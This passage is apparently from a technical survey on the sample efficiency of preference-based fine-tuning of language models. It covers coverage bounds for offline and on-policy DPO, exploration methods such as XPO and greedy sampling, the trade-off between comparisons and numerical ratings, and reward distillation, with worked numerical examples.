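The ratio between these numbers, 24, is the coverage factor as Kim and colleagues define it. They divide the variance of the features under the best policy by their variance under the sampling policy, in the direction where the ratio is largest. Ji and colleagues use the largest ratio of probabilities, which is 60 here and is never smaller than the variance ratio. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* proves that offline methods cannot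 avoid the coverage factor in general. For small ε, any offline learner needs at least on the order of C/(βε) samples in the worst case, times a factor for the size of the reward class, where C is the coverage factor of the best policy.

DPO can fail even when the data cover the best policy well. Suppose the reference policy never gives a third response. That response appears in no comparison, so a policy can give it a probability of 10% without changing the ratio of A to B, and therefore without changing the DPO loss. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses such a failure to prove that DPO needs data covering every policy it might return, and proves a similar result for IPO. Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem because its second stage generates responses from the policy and applies the KL penalty to them, which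 doesn't require preference labels.

### How on-policy data improve coverage

Data are on-policy when the policy being trained generates the responses. Kim and colleagues compared on-policy DPO with learners trained only on response pairs from the initial policy.

The proof of the lower bound for the second group uses a single prompt and a set of nearly uniform target policies. The initial policy rarely gives some of the responses, so most comparisons provide little information about them. On the hardest of these problems, the error in the policy's parameters after n comparisons is at least on the order of √(C/n), so reducing it to ε takes about C/ε² comparisons. Here C is the worst coverage factor among policies whose parameters are within distance R of the best policy's, and it can be as large as e^R.

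On-policy DPO avoids this limit by replacing its data as it learns:

1. The current policy generates n pairs of responses, and raters label them.
2. DPO fits a new policy to these pairs. If the current policy was within a distance r of the best one, the new policy's squared error is at most of the order of C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage factor at that distance.
3. The new policy is closer to the best one, so C(r) is smaller and the next n pairs are more informative.
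4. The process repeats until C(r) is close to 1. The squared error is then of order 1/n, as if the best policy itself had generated the pairs.

In the two-response example, suppose a first batch from the reference policy leads the learner to estimate a reward difference of 0.6 instead of the true value of 1. The resulting policy picks A 17% of the time, so 28% of its pairs compare A with B, up from 2%. The next batch is therefore 14 times as informative, even though the estimate is poor.

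The table shows the bound, without constants, over three rounds of 3,000 comparisons. It starts at a distance of 4 and uses C(r) = e^(2r), a general upper limit on coverage for these policies.

| Round | Error bound before | Coverage factor | Error bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.1 | 0.019 |

By the same formula, a learner that kept sampling from the initial policy would need about 8 million comparisons to reach 0.019, instead of 9,000. The batches must be large enough for the first round to make progress. With 100 comparisons per round, the bound after the first round would be 5.5, worse than the starting point.

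Kim and colleagues summarize the difference as C/ε² comparisons for offline learning and C · log(1/ε) for on-policy learning. Their full result for on-policy DPO is the larger of C · log(R/ε) and R²/ε², ignoring further logarithmic factors. The second term reflects randomness in the labels, which remains even with perfect coverage. With C = 2,981 and R = 4, the terms are as follows.

| Target error ε | Offline, C/ε² | On-policy, C · log(R/ε) | On-policy, R²/ε² |
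|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 298,000 | 11,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 29.8 million | 17,900 | 160,000 |

For small errors, the number of comparisons that both kinds of learner need therefore grows as 1/ε². On-policy sampling removes the coverage factor from that term, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons when initial coverage is poor but only slightly when it is good.

If C(r) falls quickly enough as the policy improves, the learner can also save comparisons by varying the batch size. It needs a large first batch because coverage is poor at the start, smaller batches as coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision. The total number of comparisons is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

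These results assume that the policies are log-linear in known features and include the best policy. They also assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the best policy's responses vary in every feature direction. Kim and colleagues set β near 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded. Each batch must exceed a threshold proportional to C. With ten features, the threshold in the proof is roughly 280,000 times C, before a logarithmic factor. Developers can use the theorem to understand why fresh data help, but not to decide how many comparisons to buy.

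### A design with two rounds

The learner can avoid the coverage factor if it can choose which responses to compare. Kim and colleagues propose taking half the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. This distribution is a version of a G-optimal design, a standard tool in experimental statistics that minimizes the largest prediction variance. In the two-response example, this distribution picks A and B equally often, so half of its pairs compare A with B from the start.

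Two rounds are then enough. The fixed half of the data keeps the first estimate from being badly wrong about any response, so the policy fitted to that estimate has good coverage. That policy generates half the data for the second round, which makes the second estimate accurate on the responses that matter. For d features and a small enough ε, each round needs about dR²/ε² comparisons, without a factor of C. The error is weighted by how much the best policy's responses vary in each direction.

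The design requires a separate calculation over all possible responses to each prompt. This is feasible when the responses come from a short list, but not when a language model can write any text.

### Experiments with language models

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO, without the special design, on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters labeled the pairs. The on-policy learner generated new pairs in each of five rounds, while the comparison DPO learner made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy learner reached clearly higher win rates and rewards. The comparison learner stopped improving early and then got slightly worse.

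They also trained Llama 3 8B on general chat prompts and measured its length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over fixed data | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

The two methods scored similarly on six tests of general ability after three rounds or passes. The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, where DPO on fixed data scored 1.6 points higher.

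The experiments show that several rounds of fresh data beat repeated use of the same data, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from better coverage. In the summary test, the on-policy learner received five times as many labels. A fairer test would give the other learner the same number of labels on new pairs from the initial policy.

The choice of pairs may also affect how quickly the optimization converges. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies DPO when the learner knows the exact gradient, so there is no sampling error. With uniformly chosen pairs, each training step reduces the error by a constant factor. With a suitable mixture of samplers, each step roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.1 falls to about 0.01 and then to about 0.0001. This faster convergence reduces the number of training steps rather than the number of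 labels.

### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Kim and colleagues use ε in their bounds for an error in the policy's parameters, but in the rest of this section ε is the penalized gap. The gap grows with the square of the parameter error, so 1/ε² for the parameters corresponds to 1/ε for the gap.

The same squared relationship let Zhao and colleagues reduce the requirement for the penalized gap from about C²/ε², where C measures coverage of every possible policy, to order 1/ε. Their 2024 analysis also showed how a second batch of data can turn the coverage factor from a multiplier into a separate cost. Their learner works as follows:

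1. It collects about D²/β² comparisons from the reference policy and fits a reward model. D² is the largest squared reward error on any response, divided by the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. With this much data, the estimated reward is within about β of the true one everywhere, apart from a shift.
2. It computes the best policy for the estimated reward. Because the reward error is at most about β, this policy's probabilities are within a constant factor of the best policy's.
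3. It collects about 1/(βε) comparisons from the new policy, refits the reward model to all the data, and computes the final policy.

Both batch sizes also include a factor for the size of the reward class and one that grows exponentially with the largest reward. The table omits both factors and compares the total of the two batches with the offline requirement of C/(βε), using β = 0.1 and coverage factors C and D² that each equal 1,000.

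| Target gap ε | Fixed dataset, C/(βε) | Two batches, D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 110,000 |

The second batch reduces the total 90-fold at a target gap of 0.001, but not at all at 0.1. The method needs only one change of policy, so it also suits human raters, who are expensive to keep on call while a model trains. However, keeping the coverage term separate depends on measuring coverage by D². When Zhao and colleagues measured it by the ratio of probabilities for policies near the reference policy, their bound still multiplied 1/(βε) by the coverage factor. They leave open whether this multiplication is necessary.

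### Logarithmic regret

When users rely on a learner while it collects data, every policy it uses matters, not just the final one. Regret is the sum of these policies' penalized gaps. If the gap after t rounds is 1/t, regret over T rounds grows with log T and is about 10 after 10,000 rounds. If the gap is 1/√t, regret grows with √T and is about 200 after 10,000 rounds.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a logarithmic bound without assuming anything about coverage. Their algorithm uses optimism: it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response, with a larger bonus for responses it knows less about, and then computes the best policy for these inflated rewards. An uncertain response therefore gets more probability until the data show what it is worth. The regret is of the order of

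(d/β) · log T · log(size of the reward class)

where d is now the eluder dimension. This measures how often a new response can surprise a learner that has already fitted all the previous ones. For linear rewards, it is about the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors, but it can be very large for richer classes.

The 2025 proof covers numerical rewards. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a similar bound for Bradley–Terry comparisons. This bound also has a limit of order √(dT), which applies when β is very small and the problem is close to ordinary reward maximization.

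The fast rate does not depend on the KL penalty's closed-form solution. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound of order (log T)² for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature stays above a positive constant. The model allows cyclic preferences but assumes that the available responses cover every feature direction. The bound grows with d⁴, where d is the number of features. With ten features, β = 1 and a coverage constant of 0.1, it falls below the paper's √T bound only after about 35 billion comparisons, if constants and other logarithmic factors are ignored.

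### When greedy sampling is enough

Optimism requires a measure of uncertainty for every response, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a learner can get logarithmic regret without such a measure. Their greedy learner fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and treats it as correct. In each round, it compares one response from the best policy for that model with one from the reference policy. They proved a similar result for preferences that may be cyclic, using a preference model in place of the reward model.

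Greedy learning often fails in ordinary reward maximization because the learner may stop trying a good response after a few unlucky results. The KL penalty prevents this. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy, so every response that the reference policy gives keeps appearing in the data. This minimum is 37% of the reference probability at β = 1, but only 0.005% at β = 0.1.

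The same argument gives an offline rate of 1/ε without pessimism. But the bound hides a large coverage cost. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the required number of comparisons is

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(size of the reward class) / ε

where C measures how well the data cover pairs from the reference policy. The number multiplying C is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. Covering the reference policy is enough because it is within a factor of e^(1/β) of the best policy, but that factor then enters the bound.

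Pessimism is still useful when the data come from another source. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses, a pessimistic learner found the best response even though no comparison included it. Wu and colleagues' guarantee does not apply there because C is infinite.

Wang and colleagues improved the analysis of greedy sampling online. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their bound replaces the eluder dimension with another factor of log T:

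(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(size of the reward class × T)

Greedy sampling therefore has a smaller bound than optimism when d is greater than e^(2/β) · log T. For T = 5,000 comparisons, d must exceed about 63 at β = 1 and about 4 billion at β = 0.1.

In simulations, the strength of the penalty affects whether greedy sampling or optimism has lower regret, but the strength at which the better method changes differs between studies. Wu and colleagues used six responses and β = 1, and found that optimism had slightly lower regret than greedy sampling. Wang and colleagues used numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and varied β from 2 to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but optimism did better when it was weak. The size of the optimistic bonus may explain the difference, since a bonus that is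 too large wastes comparisons on bad responses.

### When the best response almost never appears

At a low temperature, the best policy can depend on a response that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose response A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces A once in a million times. At β = 0.05, the best policy produces A 99.8% of the time. Online DPO starts from the reference policy and learns nothing until A appears. If it keeps the reference policy until then, there is an 82% chance that A has not appeared after 100,000 comparisons, in which case the penalized gap is 0.31.

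In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove that online DPO can stay far from the best policy for many rounds. For small β, they construct a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a gap of at least 1/8. This is about six rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' theorem because that theorem requires batches larger than the initial coverage factor.

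Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The new loss is

DPO loss + α · Σ log π(reference response)

where the sum covers the reference responses from all rounds so far and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing this loss makes the reference policy's usual responses less likely, which leaves more probability for the others. In the example, the reference response is almost always B, so the bonus moves probability to A before any label favors it. If raters then preferred B, the DPO loss would move the probability back.

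The guarantee depends on the coverability coefficient, which is the coverage factor of the best possible dataset, instead of the reference policy's coverage factor. In the example, the reference policy's factor is nearly a million, but the coverability coefficient is at most 2, because a dataset with equal numbers of A and B covers any policy to within a factor of 2. XPO requires about 1/ε² comparisons, multiplied by the coverability coefficient, the logarithm of the size of the policy class and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward, but not by a factor of e^(1/β).

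The difference between XPO's rate of 1/ε² and a rate of 1/ε matters little at the low temperatures XPO is meant for. The general lower bound in Zhao and colleagues' 2024 analysis is the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so no method can guarantee a better exponent than XPO's when β is below ε. However, XPO's loss is not convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as β falls. They report no experiments. The coverability coefficient can also be very large for free text, because only the number of possible responses and the similarity of the policies in the class limit it.

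Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail at low temperatures, even if the reference policy has good coverage. If the policy settles on one response too early, both draws will usually be the same and comparing them provides no information. XPO and greedy sampling avoid this by drawing one response from the reference policy, while on-policy DPO relies on large batches instead.

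### Whether to fit a reward or a policy when data are fresh

The table gives the approximate number of samples each method needs to reach a penalized gap of ε. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the reward or policy class.

| Method | What it fits | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism with a fixed dataset | Reward | C/(βε) |
| Two batches | Reward | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
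| Greedy sampling | Reward or preference model | e^(2/β)/(βε) |
| Optimism | Reward | d/(βε), or d/ε² if that is smaller |
| On-policy DPO | Policy | C + 1/(βε) |
| XPO | Policy | Coverability/ε² |

The entry for on-policy DPO converts Kim and colleagues' result to the penalized gap, which is at most β times the squared parameter error. With R equal to 1/β, this conversion turns their R²/ε² term into 1/(βε), which matches the leading term for reward learning with two batches. For a small target gap, the bounds therefore give no reason to prefer a reward model to a policy once raters can label fresh responses. How the learner chooses responses makes a much larger difference.

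Fresh comparisons also remove DPO's problem with responses that the reference policy never gives. If the policy starts to produce such a response, that response will appear in the next batch. But fresh comparisons don't correct a policy class that is too small, as Shi and colleagues showed, or a reward class that lacks the true reward.

The main remaining difference is that a reward model can score new responses when no more human labels are available. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, scoring new responses this way raised the win rate by about 6 points. Better coverage can't explain that gain, because the learner received no new information about human preferences. Kim and colleagues instead treated their reward model as the true source of preferences, so each round did add information. If human comparisons contain almost nothing about response A, only new human labels can correct a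 mistaken score for A, however many times the reward model scores it.

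## Comparisons or numerical ratings as the data

A developer can ask people to score each response, for example from 1 to 7, instead of asking which of two responses is better. The learner can then use the scores as rewards and doesn't have to infer rewards from choices. A score also seems to contain more information than a comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) gives the example of a score with 100 possible values, whereas a comparison gives a single bit. But scores are noisy, and different people use the same scale differently.

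### How much one label tells the learner

Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines an unknown quantity. With n independent labels, the variance of a good estimate is about 1 divided by n times the information per label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison carries this much information about a reward difference u:

σ(u) · (1 − σ(u))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information that one comparison provides about the difference in reward between two responses equals the slope of the logistic curve at that difference. It is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and about 0.045 when the difference is 3, so estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons in the first case and about 2,200 in the second.

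Suppose a score equals the true reward plus noise with a known standard deviation s. If the learner splits n scores evenly between two responses, its estimate of the difference in their rewards has a variance of 4s²/n. The information per score is therefore 1/(4s²), however far apart the rewards are. At s = 1, 400 scores give a standard error of 0.1.

A rater has to read two responses to compare them but only one to score it, so it may be fairer to count two scores for each comparison. For each way of counting, the table shows the noise level in the scores at which scores and comparisons are equally informative. Below this level, scores are more informative.

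| Reward difference | Information in one comparison | Break-even noise, one score per comparison | Break-even noise, two scores per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 10 | 14 |

A binary label keeps most of the available information when the two rewards are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice depends on the difference in reward plus a random shock. If raters reported this sum exactly, each report would provide Fisher information of 1/3 about the reward difference. Naming only the winner keeps three quarters of this when the rewards are equal, but only 14% when they differ by 3.

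Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved a more general version of this result in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. For a fixed set of items, the best achievable error shrinks at the same rate whether people score the items or compare them, up to constant factors. The better choice therefore depends on the noise per label, not on the number of items or labels. The result requires a limit on how much the items can differ in quality, because the worst-case error from comparisons is otherwise infinite.

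In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* found that the average noise per label was often significantly higher when people gave scores than when they made comparisons.

### Ratings with a bias

Scores can also be biased. Earlier models added an unknown constant to each response's rating, which can put the wrong response on top and make the best policy impossible to learn. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, proposed a milder model:

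rating = h(r, ε)

Here r is the true reward and ε is random noise. The function h can distort both, but the average rating must rise with the true reward, so the best response still has the highest average. In the main example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average rating is r². The learner treats the ratings as true rewards, and its error is the reward it loses, with no KL penalty included.

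Ji and colleagues prove that even a pessimistic learner can lose a constant amount of reward, however many ratings it has in total, if the data cover the best response but contain few ratings of some poor ones. A poor response with only a few ratings can get a very high average by chance, and a penalty based only on the variance of the noise is too small to guard against this. A learner that knows the full distribution of the noise can avoid the problem by setting a larger penalty, but Ji and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

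Bias can slow learning even when the data cover every response equally. For the squared ratings, Ji and colleagues give a rate of n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). Squaring brings low rewards closer together, so responses with rewards of 0 and 0.1 have average ratings of 0 and 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 40,000 ratings to reduce the standard error to the size of that gap, compared with 400 without the bias.

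The same bias helps at the top of the scale, where rewards of 0.9 and 1 become average ratings of 0.81 and 1, and about 110 ratings are enough. The slow rate therefore matters only for prompts where even the best available response is poor. It also requires noise that stays large for poor responses. In the example of Ji and colleagues, the noise also shrinks with r², so a learner that only compared average ratings would avoid the slow rate.

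The rate for comparisons comes from adapting the bound of Zhu and colleagues, which gives n^(−1/2) under the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons therefore have the better rate when the rating bias squeezes together the rewards that matter and the comparisons don't share that bias. But the bound has a very large constant. With 100 combinations of prompt and response and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can lose at most 1, and the bound falls below 1 only after about 49 billion comparisons, even ignoring its other constants. The theorem is about exponents, so it doesn't show that comparisons need fewer labels in practice.

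### Giving comparisons the same bias

Ji and colleagues then dropped the assumption that comparisons are unbiased. In their second model, raters compare the distorted rewards instead of the true ones. For a single prompt with two responses, they prove that

ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25 · σ²

where σ² is now the variance of the rating noise and the distorted rewards lie between 0 and 1. By this formula, ratings need fewer labels whenever σ² is at most 4. The advantage of comparisons disappears because it came from assuming that they were unbiased.

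The threshold of 4 looks too favorable to ratings, though. With normally distributed noise, a direct calculation shows that ratings and comparisons need about the same number of samples when σ² is near 1, as in the first row of the table above. Suppose the distorted rewards differ by 0.2 and the learner wants to pick the better response with 95% confidence. That takes about 270 comparisons, or about 270 ratings at σ² = 1, but about 1,080 ratings at σ² = 4. The main conclusion, that the less noisy kind of label is better when both are equally biased, still holds.

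A shared bias also causes an error that neither kind of label can remove, because a KL-penalized policy depends on more than the order of the rewards. If three responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and the bias squares them, the order stays the same but the middle reward becomes 0.25. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the penalized gap then stays at 0.006 however many ratings or comparisons the learner has.

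Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons work well in practice because people's comparisons are less biased and less noisy than their ratings. The practical success of comparisons is indirect evidence for this, since it could have other causes, such as better training methods.

There is more direct evidence about language models, which often replace human raters. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. They took the answer in each pair that the judge had liked less and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only about 9% when the judge scored them separately.

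In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of the pairs, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Having to choose seems to make a judge rely on differences it would otherwise ignore.

These results are good evidence that comparisons can be biased, at least for AI judges, but weaker evidence that scores are better. The flip test did not measure accuracy, and a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will rarely change its scores but will also miss real differences in quality.

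### What a badly calibrated score still reveals

Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, argue for using scores even when each person's scale is arbitrary. They assume only that a person's scores put items in the right order, and prove that some estimators that use the scores always do better than every estimator that uses only the order.

For example, a harsh rater would give response A a 3 and response B a 1, while a generous rater would give them 9 and 8. If each rater scores only one response, chosen at random, there are no rankings, so a learner that relies on them has to guess. Always picking the higher score does no better, because it is right only when the generous rater scores A, which happens half the time.

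Now suppose the learner picks the higher-scored response with a probability of 50% plus 5 percentage points for each point of difference in score. If the generous rater scores A, A gets 9 and B gets 1, so the learner picks A 90% of the time. Otherwise A gets 3 and B gets 8, and the learner picks A 25% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, it is right 57.5% of the time.

This is consistent with the result for biased ratings. Wang and Shah compare scores with the rankings those scores imply, whereas Ji and colleagues compare scores with people's direct choices, which may be less biased.

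### How much a preference matters

Comparisons also leave out how important a difference is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons even though model A is far better overall.

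The same idea leads to an impossibility result. Two developers may agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree on which prompts matter most. Both would produce the same comparison data but want different models, so no algorithm that uses only the comparisons can satisfy both. This matters when a policy can't give the best response to every prompt. In one DPO run, 27% of validation examples had a higher loss at the end of training than at the start, although the average loss fell.

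The proof assumes that the better response always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate would show how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that win rates may not measure importance, because nearly everyone prefers answers without spelling mistakes and answers without dangerous medical advice, though avoiding the dangerous advice matters far more.

They asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such answers. The raters reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. The training method, cardinal DPO, replaces DPO's logistic loss with

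( β · index − amount )²

where the index puts the response being paid for first. Because each amount is a numerical rating of a difference, the method combines features of ratings and comparisons. It could also help in the earlier example where a minority of raters felt much more strongly than the majority, provided that amounts from different people are comparable.

Whitfill and Slocum tested cardinal DPO in three ways:

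- **A choice between two models.** The models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%.
- **Simulated labels.** An existing reward model supplied the true rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model. Cardinal DPO earned 50% more reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.
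- **Human labels.** The two methods preferred the better response equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each case by the amount raters would pay, cardinal DPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it won 5.9% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model, and DPO won 3.8%.

The first test is the most convincing because it used human labels and measured what the raters wanted. In the simulation, cardinal DPO received exact reward differences, while DPO received only their signs, with no random disagreement from which it could have learned their size. The simulation therefore shows only how much perfect scores could help, and the gains with human labels were much smaller.

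### Using both kinds of label

In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item. In simulations with 100 items and equal costs per label, ratings, comparisons and an even mixture gave nearly the same accuracy, with comparisons slightly ahead. This is unsurprising, since the model generates both kinds of label in the same way.

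A mixture of comparisons and ratings did better once comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, errors on the best items counted most, and the learner used the ratings to decide which items to compare. In the clearest case, the items fell into five known groups and a comparison cost as much as eight ratings. Accuracy, measured as a weighted correlation with the true scores, was about 0.6 with either kind of label alone and over 0.9 with both. It stayed near 0.9 as long as each kind received at least 10% of the budget.

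Fisher information helps explain this. Suppose two excellent items are both about 6 units better than the reference item. Under a logistic curve, a like-or-dislike rating of either one provides Fisher information of only 0.0025, because nearly everyone likes it. A comparison between the two provides 0.25, which is 100 times as much information for eight times the cost. A learner can therefore use the cheaper ratings to find the good items and then use comparisons to rank them.

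The learner that mixed ratings and comparisons also used the ratings to choose its pairs, while the learner that used only comparisons drew its pairs at random. Some of the gain may therefore come from better pair selection instead of from having two kinds of label. The simulations also assumed the relative costs of ratings and comparisons instead of measuring them.

### Learning from preferences with a method built for rewards

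In tasks with many steps, ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for everything the policy tries. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* describes an interface that supplies these numbers from comparisons:

1. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far.
2. When the learning algorithm asks for a reward, the interface checks whether these functions nearly agree. If they do, it returns one of their values without asking a person.
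3. If they disagree, raters repeatedly compare the new behavior with a fixed baseline. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference and removes the functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm then needs as many interactions with its environment as it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is of the order of

d² / (α² · g²)

where d measures the complexity of the reward class, α is the smallest slope of the link, and g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. This number doesn't grow with the number of interactions, so people do not have to label everything the policy does.

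Learning from preferences is therefore no harder in terms of interactions, but it may require many more labels. Take a one-step task with 100 combinations of prompt and response and rewards between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are 100/ε² numerical rewards or about 260,000/ε² comparisons. Because these are upper bounds, the real difference may be smaller. For a language model, human labels cost much more than generated responses, so the number of labels matters more than the number of interactions.

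The interface also requires a known link. The paper proves that if there are even two possible links, the best policy may be impossible to determine. A learner that knows only the order of the rewards can't determine whether to prefer a certain, moderate reward or a gamble on a larger one.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare preferences with a single score for a whole sequence of steps. For both, they prove that the number of samples needed is at most of the order of

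C · H³ / ε²

times a factor for the size of the function classes, where C is the coverability coefficient and H is the number of steps. The bounds match in form, but the one for preferences hides a constant that depends on how sharply raters distinguish between sequences. The result therefore doesn't mean that one comparison is worth as much as one score.

Scores have a clearer advantage when the learner gets one for each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks with d reward parameters where learning from step-by-step scores takes about d²/ε² samples, while learning from a single final score takes exponentially many in d. A comparison of whole sequences gives even less information than a final score, so it has the same problem. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail no matter how much data the learner collects, because the policy may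 never visit the places where the reward model is wrong. Their algorithm avoids this failure by fitting the rewards and the values of future steps together.

### Scores from a reward model

In reward distillation, the policy learns to match the numerical scores of a reward model fitted to comparisons. For each pair of new responses, the learner minimizes the squared difference between β times the index and the difference in the reward model's scores. For the same pair, DPO would use only a label marking the winner, often drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

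Learning from the scores can be faster because they contain no random noise. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of on-policy distillation shrinks as 1/n, compared with n^(−1/2) for on-policy DPO. With linear features, a limited number of suitable pairs determines the policy exactly, as in solving a system of equations.

But n here counts pairs that the reward model scores, not human labels, and the reward model's error remains in the bound. The fast rate also requires a policy class that can represent the reward model; otherwise, the rate slows to n^(−1/2). Distillation thus speeds up the second stage of two-stage RLHF but does not reduce the number of comparisons needed in the first.

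The faster rate made little difference in the Llama 3 8B experiments described earlier. After three on-policy rounds, a version of distillation that used the reward model's win probabilities had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.0%, compared with 45.4% for DPO. Without the length adjustment, distillation was ahead, 44.1% to 43.5%. On fixed data, this version reached 36.5%, nearly 5 points below DPO.

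The choice of reference policy also matters when distillation runs for several rounds. REBEL, an earlier method, penalizes departures from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. Each round then adds the full reward again, so five rounds are equivalent to dividing β by five. The policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response. In the experiments, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues corrected this by subtracting part of the reward that the policy had already learned, and their version was still improving in the fifth round, when its win rate was 44.1%.
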